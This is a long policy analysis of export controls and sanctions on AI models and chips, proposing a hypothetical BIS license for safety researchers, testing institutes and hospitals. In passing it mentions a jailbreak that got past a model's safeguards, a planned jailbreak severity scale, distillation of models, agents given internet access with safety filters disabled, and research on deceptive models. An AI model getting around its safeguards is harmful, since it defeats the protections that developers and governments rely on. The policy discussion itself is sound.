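These counts cover AI as a whole. In AI safety, China has been the largest source of foreign co-authors for American researchers since 2017, according to Bucknall and colleagues, whose complete data end in 2022. Most American safety papers, however, have no foreign co-author.

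Interviews suggest that tension can discourage even lawful work. A computer science professor at an American public university told The Wire China that he is very careful in dealing with Chinese colleagues, although his research is public. Ren Mengye of New York University said people worry about whether to even give a talk at a Chinese university. Export law rarely restricts a talk about published work, so much of this caution goes beyond what the law requires.

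Less joint work may also mean weaker research. Evans and Rahwan analyzed five million AI papers in *China and the US produce more impactful AI research when collaborating together* and found that joint work between the two countries had more impact. This does not prove that collaboration improves a paper, because successful scientists may find foreign partners more easily.

### Should a carve-out include Chinese researchers?

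The main argument for extending safety research exceptions to scientists in rival countries is that an accident with a Chinese model could harm Americans too. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) tries to estimate the benefit of shared effort by modeling a leading country and a following one that both pause work on AI capabilities for 36 months. If the follower also matches the leader's safety research, the estimated chance of a global catastrophe falls from 2.3 to 1.6 percent.

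The model assumes that safety research does not help the follower catch up, which opponents of sharing dispute. If the follower learned a training method that also made its AI models more capable, the benefit would shrink and might disappear. The estimate also depends on a mutual pause, which neither country has agreed to.

Former American officials quoted in *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026) said that safety talks also give Washington insight into China's advances and vulnerabilities. China can presumably learn about American weaknesses in the same way.

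Opponents can point to distillation, which means training a model on other models' answers. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* connects the Chinese model's results on hacking tests with allegations that it was partly trained this way. A safety study usually needs far fewer answers than distillation does, so limiting a researcher's use of a closed model would reduce this risk. Such a limit would not help once a researcher has the weights, and even a few elicitation techniques could help a weapons program.

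The case for including Chinese researchers is therefore strongest for verification, general standards and incidents that developers have already fixed. But researchers who publish this work seldom need an exception. An exception would help most with exchanges that must stay confidential, because keeping a method secret can bring it under the EAR. For example, an American engineer may want to show a Chinese colleague a secret method for checking how a data center uses its chips, so that they can look for ways to cheat it before inspectors rely on it.

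## Essential services that run on foreign software and AI

A clinic that expects sanctions can buy six months of dressings in advance, but it cannot stockpile email, cloud storage or an AI model's answers, because someone else runs the computers that provide them and can cut off access in minutes. The clinic may also lose the patient records stored on those computers. Software installed on the clinic's own machines is less exposed to a cutoff. For example, a downloaded open-weight model keeps working after its developer cuts ties, although it may get no more updates.

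Services also depend on other services. *Taking a Bite Out of the Forbidden Fruit* (2026), a study of Iranian app stores, reports that Iranians lost access to Khan Academy, a free teaching site, because it used Google App Engine, a hosting service that Google had blocked in Iran. An exception for education does little to keep lessons available if the company hosting them does not use the exception.

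### The Iran internet licenses

In March 2010 OFAC allowed Americans to supply Iranians with free services for personal communication over the internet. It added paid services in 2013 and replaced that permission with General License D-1 in February 2014, according to OFAC's *Iranian Transactions and Sanctions Regulations* (2024).

Many companies did not serve Iranian users. Rostami (2017), in *Access to Information*, listed Google's Android developer products and Oracle's database software among the tools that Iranian developers could not get, and wrote that D-1 covered many such items. *The Impact of U.S. Sanctions on Internet Access in Iran*, a report by the Iranian American advocacy group NIAC, said that Google Cloud, Amazon Web Services, DigitalOcean and Apple's App Store had left the Iranian market.

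The word "personal" was part of the problem, because a company that hosts a chat service cannot easily tell whether two Iranians are discussing a wedding or a business deal. Technology companies told the US government that this limit was a sticking point, according to Iran Watch's *Briefing with Senior Administration Officials* (2022). OFAC dropped the word in General License D-2, issued in September 2022, two days after Iran's government cut off internet access for most of the population during mass protests. The new license also named more recent services, such as video conferencing, online learning and automated translation, and the cloud services that support them (U.S. Treasury (2022)).

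OFAC moved the license into its permanent regulations in May 2024. The table applies those regulations and OFAC's guidance to several cases.

| What an American company supplies | Does the license cover it? |
|---|---|
| Email, video calls or an online learning platform for an ordinary Iranian | Yes, free or paid |
| Cloud services that support a lawful sale of medicine to Iran | Yes |
| Payroll software for an Iranian business | Generally not |
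| A laptop faster than 1 "weighted teraflop", a measure of computing speed | Not since June 2024 |
| Paid video conferencing for an Iranian ministry | No; the government may receive only free, publicly available services |
| A general AI assistant | Unclear; the license does not name one |

OFAC excluded fast laptops because someone could link many of them into a powerful computer. BIS had the same concern about small purchases adding up when it limited small chip orders under the Diffusion Rule.

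If OFAC counts a state hospital as part of the Iranian government, the license allows the hospital to use a free email account but not a paid one with better security or support. The license may not cover the hospital's administrative software either, because OFAC does not treat enterprise management software as a communication tool.

OFAC tried to keep the checks manageable for cloud companies. Suppose an American cloud company hosts a French firm that offers Iranians private, encrypted internet connections. The American company has to use information it has in the ordinary course of business to check that the French firm is not blocked and that its service falls into a permitted category. It does not have to find out what each Iranian does with the connection. If the French firm sold Iranians payroll software instead, the American company would have to evaluate whether supporting that service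 was a prohibited export.

Every program sold in a package also needs its own legal basis. American banks may process payments for permitted services, but they may not debit or credit an Iranian account. A company can therefore be allowed to sell a subscription but have no convenient way to collect the fee.

OFAC suspended five Iran licenses in August 2026, but not the internet license. One of the five, General License G, had let American universities enroll Iranians in certain online undergraduate courses. An American company may still provide the video platform for such a course, but the university now probably needs a specific license to teach it.

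### What companies still block in Iran

Some services that D-2 allowed remained unavailable. *Taking a Bite Out of the Forbidden Fruit* attributes this to technology companies applying the license inconsistently. *The Right to Science Under Siege* (Jafarbeklou, 2026) describes repeated attempts to reach scientific tools from ordinary home connections in Tehran in December 2025. Google's AI assistant, Gemini, displayed a message that the country was not supported. NotebookLM, Google's AI research tool, returned an error, and Docker, which distributes ready-to-run software, refused the connection.

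Jafarbeklou treats these refusals as overcompliance, but some of them may reflect the license's limits. OFAC lists "chat" alongside instant messaging and email, so the term may not cover conversations with a machine, and a cautious lawyer could reasonably doubt whether Gemini qualifies. Jafarbeklou also criticizes Autodesk for barring Iranians from its engineering software, which is even harder to describe as a communication tool.

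Foreign companies are only one cause of Iran's isolation. Jafarbeklou reports that a domestic internet blackout in 2026 had lasted more than 70 days by May. During a blackout like that, a foreign company that unblocks its website reaches hardly anyone in Iran.

Blocking by location also fails to stop many determined users. *Where there's a will there's a way* (2024) examined research preprints and found that scientists used ChatGPT more in countries where OpenAI did not offer it. English is not the predominant language in those countries, so scientists there may have needed more help with their writing. Jafarbeklou warns that students get around blocks by turning to unverified tools that can expose their data.

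The Internet Society argues that sanctions cut Iranians off from modern security software, and it links weak Iranian defenses to a 2023 hack of the company Tapsi and a 2024 leak of judicial records. The breaches alone do not establish that sanctions had this effect, since well-equipped organizations get hacked too. The license already permits antivirus software, so a supplier that withholds it from ordinary Iranians is probably overcomplying with the sanctions.

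### GitHub's license

GitHub, a Microsoft subsidiary, hosts code for software developers around the world. In 2019, it blocked developers in Iran to comply with sanctions. MSPoweruser reported that GitHub obtained a license to resume service there after two years of work with the US government. GitHub's *Advancing developer freedom* (2021) announced that the license covered public and private services, free and paid, for individuals and organizations.

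D-1 was already in force when GitHub imposed the block, but it covered only personal communications. A company's private code is hard to describe as personal communication, so GitHub had good reason to seek its own license. A small company with few Iranian customers would probably not spend two years seeking one.

The license has worked less well for payments and AI. GitHub warns that its outside payment processors may refuse payments from Iran. It also says it is not allowed to supply Copilot, its AI coding assistant, to Iran without authorization. GitHub obtained the license before it sold Copilot, and a license for named services may not cover services the company adds later.

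Customers can also lose access to their own data. GitHub suspends access to private code in places where it has no license for private services, such as Crimea. It says that, as it understands the law, it cannot let some of these users download or delete what they stored, so a developer who has done nothing wrong can lose years of work. GitHub identifies restricted users from internet addresses and payment history, not nationality, so traveling to such a place can affect an account.

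Jafarbeklou writes that Iranians cannot download code from GitHub because foreign servers block them, but GitHub's own policy contradicts this. Her published screenshots do not include one of GitHub, so a local fault, a domestic filter or an error by GitHub could explain the difference.

### Counting blocked websites

Some websites refuse visitors because of their location, a practice called geoblocking. In *403 Forbidden*, McDonald, Bernhard and colleagues (2018) tested access from 177 countries to 10,000 popular sites. Iran, Syria, Sudan, Cuba and Russia had the highest rates of blocking, especially by financial sites, which they considered a likely result of US sanctions.

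Ablove, Chandrashekaran and colleagues (2024), in *Digital Discrimination of Users in Sanctioned States*, looked at Cuba in more detail. They had to separate blocking by websites from Cuban censorship and from a slow, unreliable network, and did so in four steps:

1. They assembled 10,093 web domains, mostly from a list of the most popular sites, plus others that Cubans had reported as blocked.
2. They tried each one from the United States and Britain and kept the 6,396 that worked.
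3. In May 2023 they tried those from a home connection in Cuba, repeating tests that might have failed because the network was slow.
4. Where a connection failed, they traced how far it had traveled. A failure at Cuba's own internet exchange suggested censorship, and one near the website's server suggested that the site had refused. Where a page did load, they compared its text with the version seen abroad and looked for a notice of refusal.

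The later study found 546 domains blocking Cuba, about 8.5 percent of those that worked elsewhere, and only 14 that Cuba was censoring. The 2018 study found 66 domains blocking Cuba, but it looked only for standard block pages from the large companies that deliver web content, so the two figures do not show how much blocking increased.

Of the 546 websites, 88 percent gave visitors no informative explanation. Some never responded, which looks the same as a bad connection. An honest notice would take a website almost no effort. Two of Amazon's block pages were identical except for the wording of the notice, which on one page was that the site was blocking the visitor's country and on the other was only that it had blocked the request.

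US rules for Cuba permit many free online services. Yet among the domains that blocked Cubans in categories the US government encourages, such as communication and education, 44 percent had a free version and blocked that too. Ablove and colleagues found no case in which the US government had punished a company for offering a free online service in Cuba.

Oppenheimer, Ablove and Ensafi (2024), in *How Geoblocking Limits Digital Access in Sanctioned States*, report that bioRxiv, a free archive of biology papers, blocked an entire country. They suggest this happened because websites have little experience with sanctions and because a special permission for free services implies that the government could withdraw it. The rules also allow online courses only up to undergraduate level without defining that level, so a cautious provider may block all its courses.

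The study does not prove that sanctions caused every block. Fewer than a third of the blocking domains mentioned sanctions compliance anywhere on their sites, and 58 were registered outside the United States. A site may instead block a country to stop fraud, and a bank may be right to refuse Cuban customers. The measurements also came from a single connection over less than two weeks. They are still much better evidence of how common refusals are than anything available for medicine, where researchers mostly had to rely on interviews.

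### Two Microsoft customers in 2025

In February 2025 the United States sanctioned Karim Khan, the chief prosecutor of the International Criminal Court in The Hague. That May the Associated Press reported, citing court staff, that Microsoft had canceled his email address and that he had moved to Proton, a Swiss provider. Microsoft said it had stayed in contact with the court throughout the process that disconnected Khan and had never stopped serving the court itself.

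In both versions, Khan lost his Microsoft account, but neither makes clear whether Microsoft or the court made the decision. American companies generally may not serve a person on OFAC's list without permission, so disconnecting him was not necessarily overcompliance. Cutting off the whole court would have been much harder to justify, because the United States had not sanctioned the court itself. The court still decided later that year to replace Microsoft's office software with a German open-source product.

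The second case involved Nayara Energy, an Indian company with a large refinery and thousands of filling stations. The Russian oil company Rosneft owns about 49 percent of it. The European Union sanctioned Nayara on July 18, 2025, and Microsoft suspended its services to the company, including email, a few days later. Nayara went to the Delhi High Court, saying that Microsoft had cut it off from its own data without notice, even though Nayara had paid for its licenses and neither American nor Indian law required the suspension.

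Microsoft restored the services about a week after suspending them. It said it was committed to its customers in India and was discussing continuity of service with the EU. Microsoft has subsidiaries and staff in Europe who must obey EU sanctions, so it may have had a legal problem even though Nayara and its refinery are in India. The quick restoration suggests that Microsoft could have avoided an immediate cutoff. It could have asked European officials first and kept the service running while it waited, though that would have risked violating the sanctions.

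### Time to find another supplier

A wind-down period lets customers keep a service for a limited time while they replace it. When BIS put Huawei on the Entity List in May 2019, telephone companies around the world, including small ones in rural America, relied on Huawei equipment. Without American software updates and parts, some of their networks might have become unsafe or stopped working. Five days after announcing the listing, BIS issued a 90-day temporary general license.

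Under the license, companies could support networks and equipment already under contract, send updates to phones already on the market and share information about security flaws. They could not use it to help Huawei build new products. BIS extended the license five times, by roughly six weeks to three months each time. It let the license expire in August 2020 but kept a narrower permission for security research needed to protect networks already in operation.

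The short extensions kept pressure on telephone companies to find other suppliers, though a company that expected another extension had less reason to hurry. The short terms also made planning difficult, because replacing a network can take years and nobody knew whether there would be another extension.

The June 2026 order on two Anthropic models had no such period. A 90-day delay for everyone would have defeated the order's purpose if the models were giving attackers new abilities. But the government could have closed the models to new users while letting known hospitals, utilities and security teams keep using them. That would have required a list of such users, which is hard to compile at short notice.

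### What cyber defenders said they lost

Two days after the order, 54 security professionals and vendors signed an open letter to Howard Lutnick, the Commerce Secretary, and Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director. *Cyber Experts Urge US to Lift Ban on Anthropic’s Frontier AI Models* (Poireault, 2026) lists Alex Stamos, a former Facebook security chief, and the chief executive of the security company Sophos among the signers. The number of signers soon passed 100, according to SC Media.

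The signers asked the government to lift the order and assess AI risks through an open, scientific process. They warned that it was dangerous to "pull the best capabilities away from defenders" while adversaries were advancing quickly. Edgard Capdevielle, who runs the industrial security company Nozomi Networks, told SC Media that such policies restrict defenders but not attackers.

The letter also argued that rival models, including a Chinese one, could find insecure code. This weakens the claim about lost defenses, since defenders could have used those models instead. The two arguments are consistent only if any good model could easily find the flaws identified during the jailbreak, while harder defensive work required Anthropic's best models. That is plausible for Mythos 5, which Anthropic considers better than any other model at finding and exploiting flaws, but less so for Fable 5, whose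 safeguards block much of that work.

Many of the signers sell security products or services, so they had a commercial interest in restoring access. The order lasted 18 days, and no publicly documented break-in appears to have resulted from it. William Wright, who runs the firm Closed Door Security and did not sign, made the more modest objection that such an abrupt cutoff would cause huge logistical problems for any critical industries that had been given access.

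Anthropic has since started something close to the scientific process the letter requested. It is drafting a common scale for jailbreaks with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. The scale would rate a jailbreak on how much it adds to what existing tools can do, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how much work it would take to use in an attack, and how easily someone could find it. Anthropic says the June jailbreak would score low on the first criterion because weaker models could do the same things. The companies writing the scale also sell or use AI models, so a government may want its own testers to do the scoring.

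### Project Glasswing and the verification programs

Project Glasswing began in April 2026, when Anthropic gave a limited group access to a version of Mythos. Chatham House notes that the project's members repair web browsers as well as their own systems, so foreigners can benefit without having the model. When an American company fixes its browser, a hospital in Kenya that installs the update gets the same protection. But Glasswing doesn't fix flaws in a records system that the hospital wrote itself.

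The hospital's security team would need its own access for that. It has been able to use Fable 5 since July 1, but Anthropic set that model's filters to block many ambiguous security requests, including vulnerability searches that may be purely defensive. Mythos 5 has fewer such filters, but foreign partners had to wait for it even after the order ended.

Jones reported that Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 in September 2026 through two programs that check users in advance. The Cyber Verification Program is for professionals who defend computer systems. The Life Sciences Verification Program, which Anthropic developed with the US government, had enrolled its first participants by then. Fable 5 was shut down in June because Anthropic could not tell its users apart, a problem that checks like these address.

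At launch, however, only US organizations could get Mythos 5.1. A British hospital's security team or a Brazilian vaccine laboratory could not get it even by proving their identity and work. Governments at the G7, a group of large, wealthy democracies, have discussed a "trusted partners" scheme for access to advanced models. Chatham House warns that limiting such a scheme to certain countries would increase fears of a security gap between countries with access and those without.

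### Hospitals and public services

Cyber defenders, government testers and a legal software company had the best-documented losses in June. None of the accounts of those losses describes a patient harmed or a public service stopped because the models went offline.

This is weak reassurance, because Fable 5 had been available for only three days. Hospitals take far longer than that to test and adopt new software, so hardly any could have depended on it. Anthropic's older models stayed online, so a clinic that used one to summarize records would have been unaffected. An order against a model that hospitals had used for a year could do much more damage, even if newer models had made it less attractive to attackers.

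## What a license for safety research and essential uses would say

The June order gave Anthropic 90 minutes to comply, according to the law firm HSF Kramer. That was not enough time to work out which of the company's foreign users were hospitals, testers or researchers. If a license for such users had already existed, Anthropic could have identified them beforehand and kept serving them. Because these are export controls, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) would issue the license as a license exception, the counterpart of OFAC's general license.

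### Published proposals

Within four days of the order, G7 leaders were discussing a scheme to let a limited number of "trusted partners" use advanced American models despite the ban. Rose, Rinke and Payne (2026) reported in *G7 leaders discuss ‘trusted partners’ access for cutting-edge US AI models* that delegates talked about it mainly with Howard Lutnick, the Commerce Secretary, at a summit dinner in France. One of their diplomatic sources said the partners could be countries or companies.

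The plan to grant access to US AI models was meant to help G7 countries build stronger cyber defenses against rivals such as China, according to The Jerusalem Post's *G7 leaders discuss plan to grant access to US AI models*. That purpose would favor banks and power companies over a laboratory that studies whether models deceive their users. The summit ended with a joint promise of closer cooperation on AI, and the G7 has no formal powers, as B.T.'s *G7-ledere lover tættere samarbejde om kunstig intelligens* (2026) points out. Any exemption would therefore have had to come from Washington.

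Tech Policy Press' *AI Export Controls Need a Touchup, Not an Overhaul* deals with research more directly. It calls on BIS to create carve-outs for non-commercial research, academic projects and open-source development, "under defined safeguards". It also proposes letting tools for medicine and disaster response move more freely. Its proposal would sort models and hardware by risk and intended use, but leaves open how an exporter would verify that use.

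An article in Lawfare comes closest to naming safety research. American laboratories test whether their models could help someone build a biological weapon, and the article warns that these tests can violate export law, even when American companies run them in good faith inside the United States. It urges the government to clarify how existing rules can support such tests and then change the rules where necessary. It mainly concerns American companies' own testing, so a foreign laboratory would benefit only if the new rules also covered outsiders.

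Two proposals would have Congress set up a formal process for restricting models. The Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* accepts that a president may need a temporary power to restrict a model, but calls for disclosure, access to the courts and possibly a congressional override. *Check Before Launch* (Sexton, 2026), from the think tank Third Way, would require the government or licensed private auditors to vet every frontier model before release. Decisions to block a model would be time-limited and as reversible as possible, and trusted defenders of critical infrastructure would get new models first.

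| Proposal | Main idea | What a foreign safety laboratory would gain |
|---|---|---|
| G7 discussions | Access for trusted countries or companies | Access, if Washington accepted it or its country |
| Tech Policy Press | Carve-outs for academic and non-commercial research | Probably the most, though the terms are undefined |
| Lawfare | Export rules that do not impede safety tests | Little, unless the rules covered outside testers |
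| Center for American Progress | Disclosure, courts and congressional control | A better chance of learning why it lost access |
| Sexton | Vetting before release, with time-limited decisions | A shorter cutoff, perhaps |

Neither statutory proposal mentions safety research abroad. Both concern how the government decides to restrict a model, and a fair decision could still cut the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) off from the model.

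### Country, item, activity or institution

Permission by country is simplest for exporters. In November 2026 the Commerce Department agreed with Qatar's government to allow exports of tens of billions of dollars' worth of advanced chips, according to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Commerce Department Announces SI Partnership Deal with Qatar* (2026). ("SI" is short for "Super Intelligence", the administration's term for AI.) But such an agreement helps anyone who buys chips in the chosen country and leaves out careful laboratories in countries without one.

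A permission based on the item can limit how much damage a mistake does. The Diffusion Rule's exception for small chip orders worked this way. rebuilding.tech's *Conditional Export Controls on AI Chips* proposed lowering that exception's yearly cap and being more lenient with chips that have security features to make smuggling or misuse harder. Quantity limits don't work for model weights, because one copy is enough.

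A license that permits specific activities fits the purpose best but is the hardest to check, because research on how a model helps attackers has the same subject as preparing an attack. The wording is also a problem. RUSI observes that the British and American testing bodies have both moved from "safety" toward "security", and that some private evaluators are leaning the same way. A lawyer could therefore reasonably doubt whether a license covering only "AI safety research" included a test of hacking ability.

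Safety research is easier to define by what a laboratory does with its access. The license might require the laboratory to report flaws to the developer, publish its general findings and refrain from training a rival model. A dishonest laboratory could agree to these terms and then break them, so the license also needs restrictions that limit the harm if that happens.

Granting permission by institution avoids most arguments about definitions, since anyone can check whether AISI is on a list. But it also lets whoever writes the list reward friends. A sensible license would use a list for government testers, registration and quantity limits for researchers, and proof of existing use for hospitals.

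### Automatic permission or an application

Requiring an application for each project would let BIS review every one, but it would take more staff than registering laboratories. Suppose 1,000 foreign laboratories each run four projects a year, and an official needs six hours to review each application. That is 24,000 hours a year, or about 13 full-time officials. If each laboratory instead registered once every two years, and each registration also took six hours to review, BIS would need fewer than two. These figures are invented, but if both kinds of review take the same time, the ratio between the two workloads depends only on how often laboratories must file.

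The reviewers would also need technical help, most obviously from CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing body. Sexton considers CAISI's $15 million budget too small for it to assess even the models systematically, and wants at least $100 million a year.

Registration should take effect automatically if BIS does not answer in time, as some humanitarian requests do under EU sanctions. Otherwise, registrants could face the same open-ended wait as applicants for OFAC licenses.

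### Nationality or employer

The June 12 order depended on users' nationality, which online services do not normally know. R Street Institute, a think tank that favors free markets, adds that users can easily fake their location and that nothing in the order stopped an American from forwarding a model's answers to a foreigner. HSF Kramer reports that Anthropic has since changed its privacy policy to let it collect citizenship data. That would make a nationality test more workable, but the test would still exclude a British tester while admitting a careless American.

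Lutnick's letter of June 26 instead granted exemptions by employer, covering listed organizations "and their foreign national employees", as quoted in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* (Reddie, 2026). An employer can train its staff and dismiss anyone who breaks the rules.

Universities are a harder case because many people who use a laboratory's account are students or visitors. A license could cover everyone who works under the laboratory's supervision, as long as the laboratory controls their access. American universities and defense companies already use technology control plans to do this. Just Security's *AI Model Outputs Demand the Attention of Export Control Agencies* recommends such plans for AI developers' staff, with screening, training, regular audits and logs of how people use the models. A small laboratory could follow a shorter version.

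### Security duties and a safe harbor

Just Security argues that when a model's answer contains controlled information, the developer is probably the exporter because it decides who gets access. The developer could then owe a penalty even if a user had used a jailbreak to get the information.

Safety testing may produce information covered by the State Department's arms-export rules, which BIS cannot waive. The Law Reform Institute asked models from four leading American developers about several kinds of military equipment, without using jailbreaks. Every model produced information in at least one category that would probably fall under those rules. The testers did not build anything to check whether the answers were correct. Still, a foreign institute that tests for weapons knowledge will sometimes obtain it, so a complete carve-out would need a matching exemption from the State Department.

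Penalties apply to unauthorized exports, so BIS could write a safe harbor into the license by making authorization depend on the exporter's own steps. If a developer checked a public register, kept to the limits and reported problems, its export would stay lawful even if the laboratory had lied. The register would reduce the cost of checking, and the safe harbor would reduce the expected cost of a violation. These are the two costs that deter firms from small lawful deals.

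Reddie warns that controls on the use of AI push responsibility onto companies, which then have to judge users' intentions. A register would leave more of that judgment to the government. But the safe harbor should not protect a developer that ignores obvious signs of fraud.

The license would need to limit how many answers a laboratory can collect from a model, because answers can be used to train a copy. A laboratory might ask 1,000 test questions ten times each under 20 conditions, for a total of 200,000 answers. With a limit of one million answers a year, it could run five such studies. Someone who wanted 50 million answers in a year to train a rival model would need 50 registered laboratories. Nobody knows exactly how many answers make copying worthwhile, and a smaller number of very good answers might be enough, so BIS would have to revise the limit as training methods changed.

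Refusing to register laboratories would not stop copying either, because people willing to open false accounts do not depend on a research license. The International Center for Law & Economics' *Open Models, Closed Minds* notes that the White House response to the Chinese model Kimi K3 concerned conduct that, by the government's own account, involved fraudulent access to models and smuggled chips.

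### Notice, expiry and appeal

Morrison Foerster reports that the November 2026 rule on chips allows existing data centers 90 days and gives certain shipments already on their way 30 days to arrive. A similar period would give hospitals time to move to another model. An attacker could also use that time, so BIS needs a way to shorten the period when the danger is immediate.

An expiry date forces officials to review limits that may be outdated. It can also leave people who rely on the license unsure whether it will be renewed, as telephone companies found with the Huawei extensions. Requiring BIS to announce its decision months ahead could prevent much of this uncertainty.

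Appeals matter most for users whom BIS removes from a list. A laboratory that lost access because its name resembled a blocked company's could clear up the mistake in a few days if someone were required to hear its appeal. Court cases are too slow for this, as Legion found when it sued over the June order.

### A sample license

The license below is hypothetical, and its numbers are only starting points. It would apply to any AI model or chip for which BIS required a license, including under an is-informed letter like the one Anthropic received in June. It would also cover later controls on weights. BIS has withdrawn the Diffusion Rule but keeps the legal authority behind the rule, as *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026) notes.

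*Part A: Testing institutes*

1. A developer may give a foreign government's AI testing institute access to a model in order to test it, if BIS has put the institute on a public list. This includes unreleased models, versions without safeguards, weights and technical data.
2. The institute must keep the model in a secured system. It may connect a version without safeguards to the open internet only if the developer agrees in writing. It must report any theft or loss of control to the developer and BIS within 72 hours.
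3. The institute may share its findings with other listed institutes and with anyone responsible for fixing a flaw.

*Part B: Safety researchers*

4. A university or nonprofit laboratory may register by telling BIS who owns, funds and leads it and what risks it studies. A laboratory less than two years old also needs a listed institute or an established university to vouch for it. Registration takes effect after ten working days unless BIS objects and gives reasons.
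5. A registered laboratory may use a model over the internet, with its public safeguards on, for up to one million answers a year. It may also receive chips with a total processing performance of up to 3.2 million a year, on its own premises or in a data center that reserves them for it.
6. The laboratory may not train a general-purpose model on the answers. It must report to BIS once a year on how it used its access. BIS gains no right to approve or delay its publications.

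*Part C: Essential services*

7. A hospital, public health body, emergency service or utility that already uses a model when BIS restricts it may continue for 90 days, over the internet and with the public safeguards on. Companies that supply the service to it may continue to do so.
8. BIS may shorten this period to three days if it states in writing that continued use creates an urgent danger.

*Part D: Terms for everyone*

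9. The license covers people of any nationality who work or study under the organization's supervision, unless they are on a US restricted-party list.
10. It does not cover military or intelligence work, organizations on such a list, or organizations with their headquarters or ultimate parent in Macau or a country under a US arms embargo. These organizations may apply for a specific license.
11. An exporter that checks the public lists, keeps to the limits, keeps records for five years and promptly reports violations is authorized even if the user lied, unless the exporter knew or had reason to know.
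12. A later order leaves this license in force unless the order names the part it suspends and gives reasons. A suspension ends after 30 days unless BIS renews it. Anyone who loses access may appeal to an official who did not make the decision and who must answer within ten working days. BIS may keep classified reasons from the public but not from that official.
13. The license lasts three years. BIS must announce at least six months beforehand whether it will renew it.

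Paragraph 6 protects researchers' freedom to publish because a government veto over publication could disqualify their work from the EAR's exclusion for fundamental research. Part B does not cover model weights, because a fake laboratory that obtained them could keep them forever. Researchers who want to study a closed model's internals would still have to apply for a specific license, work inside a listed institute or use open-weight models instead.

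### Four cases

Suppose AISI is halfway through testing an unreleased model when BIS sends the developer a letter like the one from June 12. Under Part A, testing continues. A German citizen on AISI's staff and a visiting Canadian tester can both take part because they work under AISI's supervision. To stop the test, BIS has to suspend Part A by name and explain why, so officials could not cut off an ally's testers without noticing.

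The security terms would also have applied to AISI's July 2026 incident. Under paragraph 2, AISI would have needed the developer's written agreement before giving agents with disabled safety filters access to the open internet. The developer might still have agreed, but it would have had a chance to ask about the risks first.

Part A would not have helped against the White House request of September 2026, because no license was missing. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) reports that the government has also kept its voluntary framework for new models secret, and that it is unclear whether the framework rules out sharing those models with foreign governments.

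In the second case, a university in São Paulo wants to rent 100 H100s to study deception in open-weight models. It can already rent them from an American company's data center in Brazil without a license of its own. Part B matters if the university needs a Brazilian-owned data center, perhaps because the American ones are full. After the university registers, an exporter could ship the chips to the Brazilian company, because their combined performance of about 1.6 million is half the yearly limit.

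The company would have to reserve the chips for the university, which would make them expensive. If the university uses them 40 percent of the time, the company has to recover their whole cost from those hours, so it must charge 2.5 times the hourly price it could charge if the chips were always in use. Letting other customers use the idle hours would lower the price, but it would also make diversion easy. The university may do better to buy fewer chips and run them itself.

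The third case is a hospital in Nairobi that has used an American model for a year, through a Kenyan software company, to summarize patients' records. When BIS restricts the model on a Friday night, paragraph 7 gives both the hospital and the company 90 more days of access without applying. However, the company also serves law firms, which must lose access at once. If the company has never recorded which accounts belong to hospitals, it may shut off everyone, as Anthropic did. The license would work much better if developers and their resellers marked essential users in advance.

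An attacker who stole the hospital's password could also keep using the model. The safeguards stay on, so this is most dangerous when BIS has restricted the model because of a jailbreak that gets around them. In that case, BIS could cut the period to three days, which would give the hospital enough time to save its records and perhaps switch to an older model, but not to test the replacement properly. A hospital that relies on one model for urgent decisions therefore still needs a backup.

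The last user is a fraud. A Chinese AI company on the Entity List secretly pays for a new "model safety institute" in Singapore, which registers under Part B and names two local directors as its owners. Because the institute is new, it needs an established university or a listed institute to vouch for it. A careful sponsor would ask where the money comes from, but the institute might find one that doesn't, and BIS might also miss the connection.

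If the institute passes the checks, it can collect a million answers and about 200 H100s in a year, but it can't get the model's weights or a version without safeguards. The developer and the chip seller are protected if they followed the required steps. The institute's directors have lied to BIS and can be prosecuted if they come within reach of an American court, though the chips may be in China by then.

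The company could pay for more institutes. If it paid for five, and BIS and the sponsors had an independent 50 percent chance of catching each one, there would be about a 3 percent chance that all five got through, but about a 97 percent chance that at least one did. So Part B can make large-scale smuggling difficult, but it should never allow anything that would be disastrous if even one bad actor obtained it. Requiring chips with security features, as rebuilding.tech suggests, could reduce the loss further.

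These precautions would burden honest newcomers. A good two-person laboratory in Jakarta, with no publications and one private donor, looks much like a fraudulent one. The sponsor rule gives it a way to qualify but makes it depend on better-known institutions.

### The case for official discretion

Some officials would object to binding themselves in this way. In October 2026 Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer and a vice chair of the White House's AI task force, said that export controls were an appropriate way to keep AI companies in line. He said the administration could be counted on "to act with urgency should there ever be a real issue" (Stan, 2026, *Emil Michael says export controls can keep AI labs in line*). As evidence, he said that Anthropic had refused to pull back a jailbroken model and was under export controls within two hours.

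Other officials have defended the June order in similar terms. Jacob Helberg, the under secretary of state for economic affairs, said it was meant to keep infrastructure safe (Seth, 2026, *Anthropic, China and why Pax Silica architect thinks US can keep AI*). A senior official blamed the order on Anthropic's "recklessness" in responding to the government's concerns (Lawrence, 2026, *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*).

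The argument behind these remarks is serious. A new model can have abilities that nobody foresaw when writing the rules. Officials may have intelligence that a trusted partner has been compromised but be unable to say so publicly. A front company can also use published limits to see exactly how to stay below them. And a developer may take a warning more seriously if it knows that the government can restrict its model the same evening.

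The need for speed is a good reason to write a license beforehand. In two hours, the government could not compile a list of foreign hospitals and testing institutes, but it could send an order that exempts those already on a list. It would also keep most of its leverage, because a developer that could serve only testers, registered researchers and, for 90 days, hospitals would still lose nearly all its foreign customers.

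A better objection to the sample license is that it could expose secret intelligence. BIS might learn that spies had entered a listed institute's network. Paragraph 12 lets it suspend Part A at once, but only if it gives reasons, and even a vague reason could reveal what American intelligence knew. An official could reasonably want the power to suspend a single institute without giving reasons, but then the institute could not tell a real emergency from a political dispute.

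Critics of the June order see favoritism as a real danger. The R Street Institute objected that the government had published no criteria and had acted against a company it was already fighting in court. Sexton notes that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had similar abilities but drew a very different response. The Center for American Progress concedes that restricting Mythos may have been legitimate. It worries more about secret lists, and imagines an administration giving one political party early access to a new model before an election while denying it to the other. An article for CEPA, a think tank on transatlantic relations, warns that allies would have to compete for places on a trusted-partner list from which Washington could remove them at will.

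The sample license would not end this discretion. BIS would still choose the listed institutes and decide which registrations to refuse, though it would have to do so openly and give reasons. BIS could also amend the whole license by issuing another rule, so the license would limit BIS only as long as BIS was willing to keep it.

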